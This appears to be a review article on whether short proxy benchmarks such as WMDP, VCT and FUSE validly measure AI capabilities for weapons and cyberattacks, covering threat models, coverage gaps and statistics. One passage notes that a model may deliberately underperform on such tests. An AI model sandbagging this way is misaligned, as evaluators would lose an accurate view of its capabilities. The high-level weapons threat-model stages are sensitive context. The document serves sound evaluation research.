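# Validity of short proxy tests for hazardous AI capabilities

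## What short proxy tests are and what a valid score would mean

A short proxy test for a hazardous AI capability is a fixed set of questions or small tasks that a computer can score. Evaluators use it in place of a measurement that would be too dangerous or too expensive to make. The capabilities at issue would let a language model help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer systems. The best-known public suite is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions released with *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Another, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covers troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses.

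The result of such a test is a percentage of correct answers, but developers and governments want to know whether the model would make an attack easier. The test is valid to the extent that they can safely judge this from the percentage.

### Why evaluators test by proxy

The direct test would be to let people try to build a weapon with the model's help and see how far they got. This would be dangerous and may be illegal. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or who only publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security law or the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, such as culturing low-risk bacteria or synthesising pharmaceuticals. Governments also classify much of the relevant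 data, especially on what states do with AI.

A public list of questions and answers about how to make a weapon would be a partial manual for making one, and Li and colleagues give this as their reason for not writing such a list. Their WMDP questions cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, lies near it or forms one component of it. A WMDP score is therefore an indirect measure of the hazard by design, and it is least direct where the information is most dangerous.

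Short proxy tests also save time and money. Bengio and colleagues describe comprehensive studies of real weapons development as rare and expensive, and note that earlier trials with human participants went out of date quickly as models improved. Developers need to test more often than such studies allow. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a public draft of guidance for developers, recommends testing during training, after training and once the model is part of a product. Developers can't run a laboratory trial at each of those points. WMDP cost over $200,000 to write, but running it on one more model costs very little.

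The importance of these reasons varies by field. In cybersecurity, the main reason to use a short suite is cost, because an evaluator can legally attack a computer network built for the purpose. In biology, the legal and safety reasons would remain even with unlimited funding.

### The other instruments

The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, defines a benchmark evaluation in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* as one that quantifies a model's capabilities on standardised criteria, so that results are comparable across models and over time. Short proxy suites are benchmark evaluations. Evaluators also have three slower methods.

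| Instrument | What evaluators do | Cost and speed | Distance from the real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short proxy suite | Put fixed questions to the model and score the answers automatically | Cheap and quick once written | Large: knowledge or single steps |
| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists probe the model by hand for dangerous help | Takes scarce experts' time | Smaller, but depends on who does the probing |
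| Long agent tasks | Let the model work through many steps with tools, for instance against a simulated network | Costly to build, slow to run | Small where the simulation is realistic |
| Human uplift trial | Compare people who have the model with people who do not, on the same task | Slowest and most expensive | Smallest, though the task is usually a harmless stand-in |

Researchers disagree about how much weight the top row deserves. In the position paper *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety testing relies on static benchmarks and red-teaming when it should measure uplift, the extra harm a person could do with the model beyond what conventional tools already allow. For example, a model that knows everything in the standard textbooks will score well on a quiz but provide little uplift to a user who has the textbooks.

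In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with cheap automated tests to indicate that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, then using more expensive and precise measurements where the first results are inconclusive or worrying. It also cautions that a worrying result on a cheap benchmark may not be confirmed by more realistic testing.

The better measure, or criterion, used to check a suite is normally an uplift trial or a long simulation, and in biology even the trial will use a benign task. Even if a suite predicted the criterion perfectly, evaluators would still have to infer harm from the criterion.

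### Validity, reliability and the two kinds of error

Evaluators have borrowed their vocabulary for all this from psychological testing and from medicine.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg now and 74 kg a minute later is unreliable. A scale that always shows 4 kg too much is reliable but wrong, so reliability alone doesn't show that a test is valid.

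Content validity is the degree to which a test's items represent all the important parts of the ability being tested. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park has poor content validity, even if the examiner marks it carefully. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later or more direct result. For example, a university might check whether entrance exam marks forecast first-year marks.

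Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. It is the hardest of these to establish because we can't observe the ability separately and compare it with the score. For example, a child who calculates well but reads badly will fail an arithmetic test made of long word problems, and a teacher who treats the mark as a measure of arithmetic will wrongly conclude that the child calculates badly.

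Sensitivity and specificity describe how accurate a test's yes-or-no decisions are. Suppose a clinic screens 100 people who have a disease and 100 who do not, and the test flags 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. Its sensitivity is 90%, the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is 80%, the share of healthy people it does not flag. In AI testing, models that have the hazardous capability correspond to the ill people, and the suite flags models that score above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the hazardous models but also flags more harmless ones. An evaluator needs high sensitivity to conclude from a low score that the capability is absent (rule-out), and high specificity to conclude from a high score that it is present (rule-in).

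Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity depends on the claim someone makes from a score, and that a claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured. Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that it can also solve textbook linear algebra is a small step, but concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a very large one. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from the same research group, turns this into three questions: what is the claim, what was tested, and do the two match?

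The same questions apply to hazard suites. In Li and colleagues' own results, GPT-4 answered 81.6% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. This score supports the claim that GPT-4 would do well on further questions of the same sort. It does not by itself show that GPT-4 could guide a novice through making a pathogen, which would also depend on planning, laboratory practice and the novice.

### The asymmetry between low and high scores

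Li and colleagues make a more careful claim. They write that models with a low score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use", but that models with a high score are not necessarily unsafe, since they may lack the reasoning ability to combine the knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. On this view, a suite is a screening test. In an appendix, they propose that models scoring above some threshold could go on to fuller evaluation, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts.

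It helps to write out what each half assumes. Let H stand for a model that has the hazardous capability, K for one that has the knowledge in the questions, and S for one that scores above the cut-off. The first half needs two links:

- H implies K: no model can be hazardous without this knowledge.
- K implies S: every model with the knowledge shows it in its score.

If both hold, a low score rules out K, and therefore H. In practice both are matters of degree, and the weaknesses multiply. If 95% of hazardous models had the knowledge, and 90% of those showed it on the test, the evaluator could count on a sensitivity of only about 0.95 × 0.90, or 86%. (These figures are purely illustrative.)

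The link from H to K can fail when a model looks up missing knowledge during use, or when an attack takes a route that the question writers never considered. Li and colleagues concede that a static benchmark cannot anticipate how threats will change. The link can also fail if the questions are too hard, because failure to recall obscure facts that no attacker needs is very little evidence of inability. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, writing about red teams that test safeguards, advises that a proxy task should be at least as easy as the real harm. The same reasoning applies here, since failure at a task easier than an attack is evidence that the model could not manage the attack.

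The link from K to S fails when a model's answers don't reflect all its knowledge, because it refuses to answer, the prompt suits it badly, or it deliberately underperforms. Later training can also change the score. Li and colleagues used a method called unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from models, and the scores fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they then trained one of these models further on cybersecurity text, its score recovered. A low score therefore describes only the model as tested, which is weak assurance if anyone can download the weights and train it further.

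A high score would show danger only if the links ran the other way, with S implying K and K implying H. Li and colleagues give reasons to doubt both. A model that has memorised a sentence from a paper may pick the right option as often as one that understands the subject, and many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the training data. The second link is doubtful because an attacker needs equipment and materials as well as facts, and critics of knowledge tests often call these the true bottleneck. The WMDP paper replies that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck, and that some knowledge, such as how to get past the screening of DNA orders, directly eases it. This seems a good reason to measure knowledge, but it falls well short of justifying the assumption that knowledge is sufficient.

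Li and colleagues withdrew 122 biology questions from the suite that they judged too sensitive to publish, and later gave them to two open models, before and after unlearning. Each time, accuracy on the withheld questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. This supports the idea that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones. However, the evidence comes from only two models and only compares written questions with other written questions, so it does not support their stronger claim that models with lower scores are "less capable for malicious use".

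Because of this asymmetry, short proxy tests become less informative as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems now match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Scores that high don't rule out a hazardous capability, but they don't establish one either.

### How often benchmark authors establish validity

Hazard suites, like many other benchmarks, rest on assumptions that few people have tested. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read these papers and kept 445, recording for each how its authors defined the ability, chose the tasks,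 scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were of contested concepts with no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so for the rest a reader cannot tell whether the gap between two models is larger than chance would produce.

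Some evidence of construct validity, which the reviewers use as an umbrella term covering the other kinds, appeared in 53.4% of the papers. The standard was low. An author's suggestion that a design better captured what users want could count as evidence, and WMDP, with its 122 withheld questions, would presumably pass too. It is more informative that 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, since that comes closest to a check of predictive validity, though making the comparison doesn't guarantee a good result.

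The counts are somewhat uncertain. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, whose agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and developers keep many of their hazard evaluations private. It is unclear whether those are better or worse validated than the published ones.

Bean and colleagues close with eight recommendations. Benchmark developers should define the ability precisely and measure only that ability, for instance by testing separately whether a model can follow the answer format. They should sample items that represent the whole task and disclose the limits of any older dataset they reuse. They should hold back some items to guard against contamination, the presence of test items in training data. They should also report uncertainty and study wrong answers to see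 whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some unrelated reason. Finally, they should justify the benchmark's validity by explaining how the definition, task and score are linked and why the benchmark is relevant to real-world use. Developers of hazard suites can follow the first seven recommendations about as well as anyone else. The last is harder for them because the real-world use is an attack, and the law, the danger and the cost prevent them from collecting the evidence that would settle the matter.

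## Choosing what to test: from threat model to questions

Bean and colleagues put a precise definition of the ability first among their recommendations. For a hazard suite there is an earlier step, which is to write down the claim that the score will have to support. The same questions can support one claim well and another badly. Evaluators usually want to make one of four claims:

- Rule-out: the model lacks the capability. The items must cover knowledge that an attacker cannot do without, on every route to the harm that the evaluator takes seriously. If the suite misses a route, a low score may be falsely reassuring.
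- Rule-in: the model has the capability. The items must cover everything that could stop an attacker, including the hardest parts.
- Ranking: model A is more capable than model B. Partial coverage is enough, provided that the missing content would put the models in the same order.
- Tracking change: this year's models are more capable than last year's. The evaluator has to keep the same items, or enough shared items to link one version to the next.

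The evaluator then checks whether the test items cover the claim. The usual tool is a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and each step they would have to take. Sorting the items by step shows which steps have too few.

### From threat model to items in WMDP

Li and colleagues wrote a threat model for each of WMDP's three fields before anyone wrote questions. In the biology model, an attacker first plans an attack (ideation), then repeats a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning until the biological agent is ready for release. The ideation questions cover past weapons programmes and terrorist attacks, published research on making pathogens more dangerous, and viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy. The building questions cover methods for reconstructing viruses and knowledge that widens access to pathogens. The testing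 and learning questions cover laboratory assays. The paper names no topic for design. The team relied mostly on the historical questions to cover release because more detail would have been too sensitive.

The cybersecurity model has four stages: gathering information about the target (reconnaissance), finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it (weaponisation), launching the attack, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. By the paper's count, 1,455 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions concern weaponisation and only 21 concern reconnaissance. Li and colleagues emphasised weaponisation because it is often the hardest stage and can take skilled people years, whereas less skilled attackers can reuse the finished tool.

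In chemistry, an attacker has to obtain materials, synthesise the compound, purify and check it, transport it undetected and deploy it. Li and colleagues expect the attacker to have trouble buying chemicals because they cannot buy from the large suppliers. Yet only 41 of the 412 chemistry questions concern procurement and 15 concern avoiding detection, while 130 cover general knowledge.

A WMDP score is a plain average, so the number of questions on a stage determines its weight. A model could get every question on procurement and detection wrong and still score 86% in chemistry, or fail all the reconnaissance questions and lose less than one percentage point in cybersecurity. An evaluator who wants to rule a capability in or out would do better to look at the score for each stage, although 15 or 21 questions are very few to base a score on.

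### Precursors, neighbours and components

The team then had to write questions about these stages without publishing anything dangerous. Li and colleagues describe three ways to do this: asking about precursors, neighbours or components. A precursor is knowledge people normally acquire before the hazardous knowledge. For example, research on enhancing known pathogens comes before developing novel ones. A neighbour is a topic close to the hazardous one. Questions about chemical synthesis, for instance, range from harmless to very sensitive, and the writers collected questions near the boundary. A component is one part of the whole, such as the trigger mechanism in a cyberweapon.

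An evaluator can infer more from questions about essential components and precursors than from questions about neighbouring knowledge. If an attack cannot work without a certain component, a model that knows nothing about that component cannot supply the whole attack from memory, so failing questions about it is good evidence that the model lacks the capability. The same is true of a precursor that nobody can skip. Neighbouring knowledge tends to accompany the hazardous knowledge because the same papers and courses cover both, but a model could have one without the other, particularly if its developer filtered the training data. Li and colleagues don't report separate scores for the three kinds of question, so a reader can't tell how much of a WMDP score supports the stronger inference.

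WMDP was also meant for testing unlearning, so its team favoured questions about offensive knowledge. A model that had unlearned biosafety procedures would be less useful to legitimate laboratories. This choice is sensible for unlearning, but an attacker also needs a lot of ordinary knowledge that defenders share, and a suite written this way will underrepresent it.

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Experts also flagged sensitive questions, which the team removed immediately. In biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay, two further experts examined every question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers helped assess the suite against U.S. export controls. The sensitivity checks make the suite safer to publish but somewhat less valid, because they remove the items closest to the hazard.

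Anyone comparing WMDP scores should also check which set of questions produced them. The WMDP paper reports 4,157 questions, with 1,520 in biology, 2,225 in cybersecurity and 412 in chemistry. Users of the public set usually give its size as 3,668. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, count 1,273 of these in biology and 408 in chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity. The public set therefore has 247 fewer questions in biology, 238 fewer in cybersecurity and 4 fewer in chemistry. The WMDP team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive, but these can explain at most half of the gap in biology. If the missing questions were easier or harder than the rest, the same model would get different scores on the two sets.

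### Practical knowledge in VCT and LAB-Bench

Ho and Berg, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed what eight AI developers disclosed about their tests for biological risk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were WMDP, VCT and the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench).

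The research organisation FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to test whether AI systems could help with ordinary biology research. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as manipulating biological sequences and interpreting figures. For one part, ProtocolQA, FutureHouse planted errors in published laboratory protocols and asked models to find the errors. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the mistakes people really make. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, so the ability to repair a corrupted one would be of little use.

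SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote VCT, describes the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* as an attempt to measure tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up in lab meetings and corridor conversations because textbooks leave it out. A typical question describes a lab experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong. The writers concentrated on virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. They left out general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology they considered too hazardous.

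The format is also stricter than WMDP's. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives the scoring rule for the current version. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others:

Accuracy = (number of questions on which the selected set equals the correct set) / (number of questions)

There is no partial credit, so someone choosing statements at random would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 times and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000, compared with one in four on WMDP. But the rule hides partial knowledge. A model that judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get full credit on 66% of four-statement questions but only 35% of ten-statement ones.

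Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. VCT is meant to test tacit knowledge that would matter in creating a pathogen, while LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general. They think many WMDP questions resemble science quiz questions, and suggest this may be because WMDP was designed to help researchers develop unlearning methods.

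Their ranking is a judgement about content, based on the questions and how they were written. They had no data showing that VCT scores predict anything better. Li and colleagues would also dispute part of the description, because they say the biology questions include some tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot experiments. Still, the argument is persuasive for rule-in, since a model that can diagnose a failed experiment has shown more of what an attacker would need than one that can recall a definition.

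For rule-out, the order could well be reversed. Expert virologists get most of VCT wrong, and its scoring is strict, so a model could do badly on it and still be able to help a beginner. Failure on WMDP's easier questions would be stronger evidence of ignorance, but by mid-2025 hardly any leading model still failed them. Ho and Berg describe both WMDP and LAB-Bench as largely saturated by then, with models scoring too near the maximum for the scores to distinguish between them.

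VCT had 322 questions when it was released. The version of July 2026 has 279, of which 172 require images. Reflection AI ran only the 107 text questions and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the full test. Comparing that result with an older score on the original questions would not be a reliable way to track progress, because the two sets of questions differ.

SecureBio has since released tests that fill some of the gaps in VCT's content. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on the general methods that VCT omits. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. World-Class Biology has 96 research questions that the model answers in its own words, and three other models grade the answers.

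Reflection AI gave all three tests and the text part of VCT to the same 13 open models, and their ranking depended on the test. Its own model, Beam, came first on human pathogens, joint third on VCT, and eighth on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. Kimi K3 led on those last two but scored below Beam on VCT. Chance probably explains some of these differences, because the tests are short and many scores were close. Even so, an evaluator ranking models by hazard should decide which of these subjects matters most before seeing the results.

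### The check with 122 withheld questions

The evidence that WMDP's questions represent the hazard comes from the 122 withheld biology questions, on which two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, did about as well as on the public ones. On the public biology questions, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 65.5% before unlearning to 29.3% after it, and Yi-34B's fell from 76.3% to 30.9%. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

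Several features of the study weaken this result. It rests on only four scores, which form two clusters, one high and one near chance. Almost any two biology quizzes would both separate a model that knows biology from one that has just lost much of that knowledge. The public and withheld questions also came from the same writing process. To remove the models' knowledge, the researchers trained them on a collection of papers that included the papers on which the public questions were based, so it is unsurprising that performance on closely related questions fell too.

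Li and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a general exam benchmark that includes a section on introductory virology. After unlearning, virology scores fell from 52.4% to 22.9% for Zephyr-7B and from 56.6% to 27.7% for Yi-34B. College biology scores fell much less, from 65.3% to 64.6% for Zephyr-7B and from 88.2% to 81.9% for Yi-34B. Scores on harmless virology questions therefore fell from well above chance to near chance, just as they did on the public and withheld questions. These results show that WMDP tracks something narrower than biology as a whole, but they cannot show that it tracks hazardous knowledge rather than virology in general.

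A larger version with dozens of models and no unlearning would be better evidence, but it would still only compare one quiz with another. Even if both quizzes ranked the models identically, researchers would have to compare WMDP scores with a criterion such as an uplift trial to find out whether they predict real ability. The withheld questions were also all in biology, so the check provides no evidence for the cybersecurity and chemistry parts of the suite.

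### What the suites leave out

None of these suites tests hands-on skill. Ho and Berg call this somatic tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily put into words, and note that multiple-choice questions generally don't test it. Sceptics about AI-assisted biological weapons regard it as a major barrier. Ho and Berg think the sceptics may somewhat overstate its importance, because virologists do not seem to consider it substantially more important than other obstacles and not all tacit knowledge is of this kind. A high VCT score should therefore worry people who see troubleshooting as the obstacle, but not necessarily those who think it is manual technique.

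Acquisition is another gap, which existing tests cover marginally at best. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say that suitable laboratories are expensive and difficult to acquire without anyone noticing. WMDP has questions about access and procurement, but they only measure whether a model knows about the subject. This barrier would matter much less for the many people who already have access to a laboratory.

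The suites also do not test long sequences of steps. They score each question separately, so the results do not show whether a model can keep a plan consistent for weeks or notice that an early mistake has ruined a later stage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some hazards may only appear in larger, end-to-end evaluations. They add that their questions do not test whether a model would give a user the right information when the user needs it.

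| Suite | What the questions cover | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Facts and short problems from each field's threat model | The most sensitive items, hands-on skill, long tasks |
| LAB-Bench | General biology research tasks | Hazardous topics, except by overlap |
| VCT | Troubleshooting virology experiments | General methods, the most hazardous virology, acquisition |

General benchmarks do not fill these gaps. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They first compared the model's labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. The model identified 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, 31 on offensive cyber capabilities, and none on evading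 human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

These counts depend on how strictly the model classified questions. It assigned only 16 MMLU questions to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category, although MMLU has a whole section on virology, so it must have excluded most background knowledge. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own for the risk assessments that the EU requires. The counts support this for general benchmarks, but they don't show how well the specialised suites WMDP, VCT and LAB-Bench cover their subjects, because none of these was among the six benchmarks.

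Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, covering topics from toxic language and bias to weapons. Developers tested only predefined risks in 81% of the benchmarks and stated which risks they had left out in just 34%. In 79%, the main or only measure was the proportion of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished degrees of severity, and the developers of 14 of these gave a principled reason for the levels.

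Most of those benchmarks do not measure hazardous capabilities, so the percentages may not hold for suites like WMDP. But the criticism about severity does apply, because WMDP gives a question on general chemistry the same weight as one on deploying a weapon. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Similarly, a model that scores half as much on WMDP is not necessarily half as dangerous.

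### FUSE and the weight of background science

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, try to cover more of the path from question to harm. Their threat model is a person with general scientific literacy, no specialist training and no laboratory, who can query a commercial model as often as they like. FUSE measures the model's knowledge, whether it keeps refusing under repeated pressure, and how usable its answers are when it complies. The procedure stays the same across fields, but for each new field evaluators supply a question bank, a set of scenarios, a set of open-ended requests and a marking scheme.

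The knowledge bank for chemistry and biology has 3,773 four-choice questions, nearly as many as WMDP. Jin and colleagues took them from two existing science benchmarks and a set of Chinese college entrance exam questions, then labelled them by how closely they relate to the hazard. Only 304 concern a specific hazard, 265 in chemistry and 39 in biology, and the other 3,469 are background science. Only 138 questions (3.7% of the bank) concern knowledge that would enable the harm or contribute to it directly.

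Jin and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that background science is what a non-expert attacker lacks. They also rescored their 12 models on the 304 questions alone. The models' order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means an identical order), and accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points on average. This suggests that the full bank is adequate for ranking models by their knowledge of chemical hazards. There are only 39 biology questions, so the result is very weak evidence about biological hazards, which many evaluators worry about most. It also cannot show that either set of questions predicts what an attacker could do.

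It is useful to measure refusal and usability as well as knowledge, because a model's knowledge did not determine how it behaved under pressure. Correlations between the three measures were only weak to moderate, from 0.33 to 0.56. But coverage is uneven. Seven of the 18 capability classes that Jin and colleagues defined have refusal scenarios but no open-ended requests. Some of the open-ended requests come from WMDP and ProtocolQA, so doubts about the content of those older suites also apply to this part of FUSE. FUSE does not cover laboratory work or long autonomous tasks.

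In FUSE, the language model that marks the answers put them in roughly the same order as three human experts did, but its marks were higher by 23.8 points out of 100 for refusal and 18.4 for harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use FUSE to rank models, not to say how dangerous any one of them is. To track change, they plan to keep some questions as anchors whenever they replace the question bank, but they have tested this only on synthetic data.

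## How many questions are enough

FUSE has 39 questions on specific biological hazards, and WMDP has 21 on reconnaissance. A model would probably get a different score on a different 39 questions about the same subject. Anyone who writes a short suite, or cuts down a long one, needs to know how large that difference is likely to be.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool that the writers could have used. The model's true score is the share of that pool it would answer correctly, and the standard error is the typical distance between the test score and the true score. For a model that answers a proportion p of n questions correctly:

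Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score should contain the true score about 95% of the time. For a model that gets 60% right:

| Number of questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 21 (WMDP reconnaissance) | ±21 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 322 (VCT at release) | ±5 points |
| 1,273 (public WMDP biology) | ±3 points |

Halving the interval takes four times as many questions, because n is under a square root.

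This formula understates the uncertainty in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests for which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets every question right, because p × (1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or Wilson's interval, an alternative formula for proportions. For a model that gets 20 out of 20, Wilson's interval runs from 84% to 100%.

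An evaluator who only wants to rank two models can compare them more precisely, without adding questions, by giving both the same set. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so some of the luck in which questions were chosen affects both scores equally and cancels out. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between the two models' scores on each question. For two models that score near 60% on 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval on the difference is about ±14 points if they answered separate sets. It is about ±10 points if they answered the same set and their results had a correlation of 0.5.

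These intervals cover only the error that comes from sampling questions at random. Writers of hazard suites choose their questions deliberately, and Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling. If the writers avoided a sensitive topic, adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the score.

### Related questions and repeated answers

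The formula also requires independent questions. Five questions about the same paper are not independent, because a model that knows the paper will tend to get all five right. Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per source, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar results are within a source. It is 0 if results from the same source are no more alike than results from different sources, and 1 if the model always gets a source's questions all right or all wrong. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally precise.

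Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on school mathematics problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. With 100 problems made up of ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. With ρ at 0.74, the simple formula predicts a 2.8-fold increase in the spread, but the real increase was about 3.5-fold. Most of the gap arose because the formula does not account for how much of a limited pool of templates each draw uses up. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with ρ at about 0.04, so the size of the effect varies a lot between benchmarks. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct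 standard error was three times the naive one.

Many WMDP biology questions came from published papers, so some probably share sources. If, for illustration, the 1,273 public questions came in groups of five with ρ at 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8 and the set would be only as precise as 707 independent questions. Qiu's results suggest that an evaluator can estimate ρ from a few earlier models before running the test, if the questions are labeled by source.

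Chance also enters through the model, which may answer the same question differently on two attempts. Miller splits the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

Variance of score = (variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question) / n

Asking every question K times divides only the variance between answers to the same question by K. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two attempts per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. On 100 questions, more attempts would narrow the interval from ±9.8 points to ±5.7 at best. An evaluator therefore can't treat 100 questions asked ten times as 1,000 questions. Miller also advises against making the model less random to get a steadier score,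 because this changes the behaviour under test.

### Reliability

Psychologists describe the cost of shortening a test in terms of reliability. For a group of models, this is the share of the variation in their scores that reflects real differences between them and not chance. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how it changes with length:

New reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the old reliability and k is the new length divided by the old length. For example, suppose an invented 1,273-question set has a reliability of 0.98. If an evaluator keeps 100 randomly chosen questions, k is 0.0786 and the reliability falls to about 0.79. Chance would then account for about a fifth of the variation between models, up from a fiftieth. With 20 questions, the reliability would be only 0.43.

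Reliability also depends on how widely the models' true scores vary. At around 60% accuracy, the figures in this example hold only if those scores have a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. If an evaluator gave the same 100 questions to leading models whose true scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the reliability would be about 0.27. A suite with high reliability across a mix of weak and strong models may therefore be unable to tell the leading models apart.

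A highly reliable test can still be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always reads 4 kg too high. Kearns (2025) makes the general point in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers want reliable estimates of capabilities, and that reliable benchmarks are only a means to that end.

Low reliability limits predictive validity, but less than proportionally. In standard test theory, the correlation between a score and a criterion shrinks with the square root of the score's reliability. If the full set in the example had a correlation of 0.50 with the results of uplift trials, the correlation for the 100-question version would be about 0.45. Asking about the wrong subject could easily lower the correlation by more than that.

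### Item response theory

A plain percentage gives every question equal weight, although some questions separate strong models from weak ones much better than others. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates these differences from the answers of many test-takers. In its two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The model's ability is θ. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance rises around that point. The amount an evaluator learns about θ from one question is its Fisher information:

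Information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question provides the most information when P, the model's probability of answering correctly, is one half. At that point, a question with discrimination a = 1 provides 0.25 units of information and one with a = 2 provides 1 unit, as much as four questions with a = 1. If the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly, the question with a = 1 provides only about 0.05 units.

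Guessing makes questions less informative. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) uses an item response formula that includes a guessing rate and a ceiling on accuracy. Under this formula, a 25% chance of guessing correctly reduces the information from a question matched to the model's ability from 0.25 to 0.15. A four-choice test would therefore need about two-thirds more of these questions to be as precise as a test without guessing.

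Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter version to six safety benchmarks, including the 1,273 public WMDP biology questions. Discrimination varied more among the WMDP questions than in any of the other five benchmarks, so a small number of questions provide most of the information that distinguishes models. WMDP therefore looks like a good candidate for shortening, although the estimates come from only 29 models.

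### Short forms and adaptive tests

An evaluator can use this information either to choose a fixed short form for all models or to have a program choose the questions for each model as the test proceeds.

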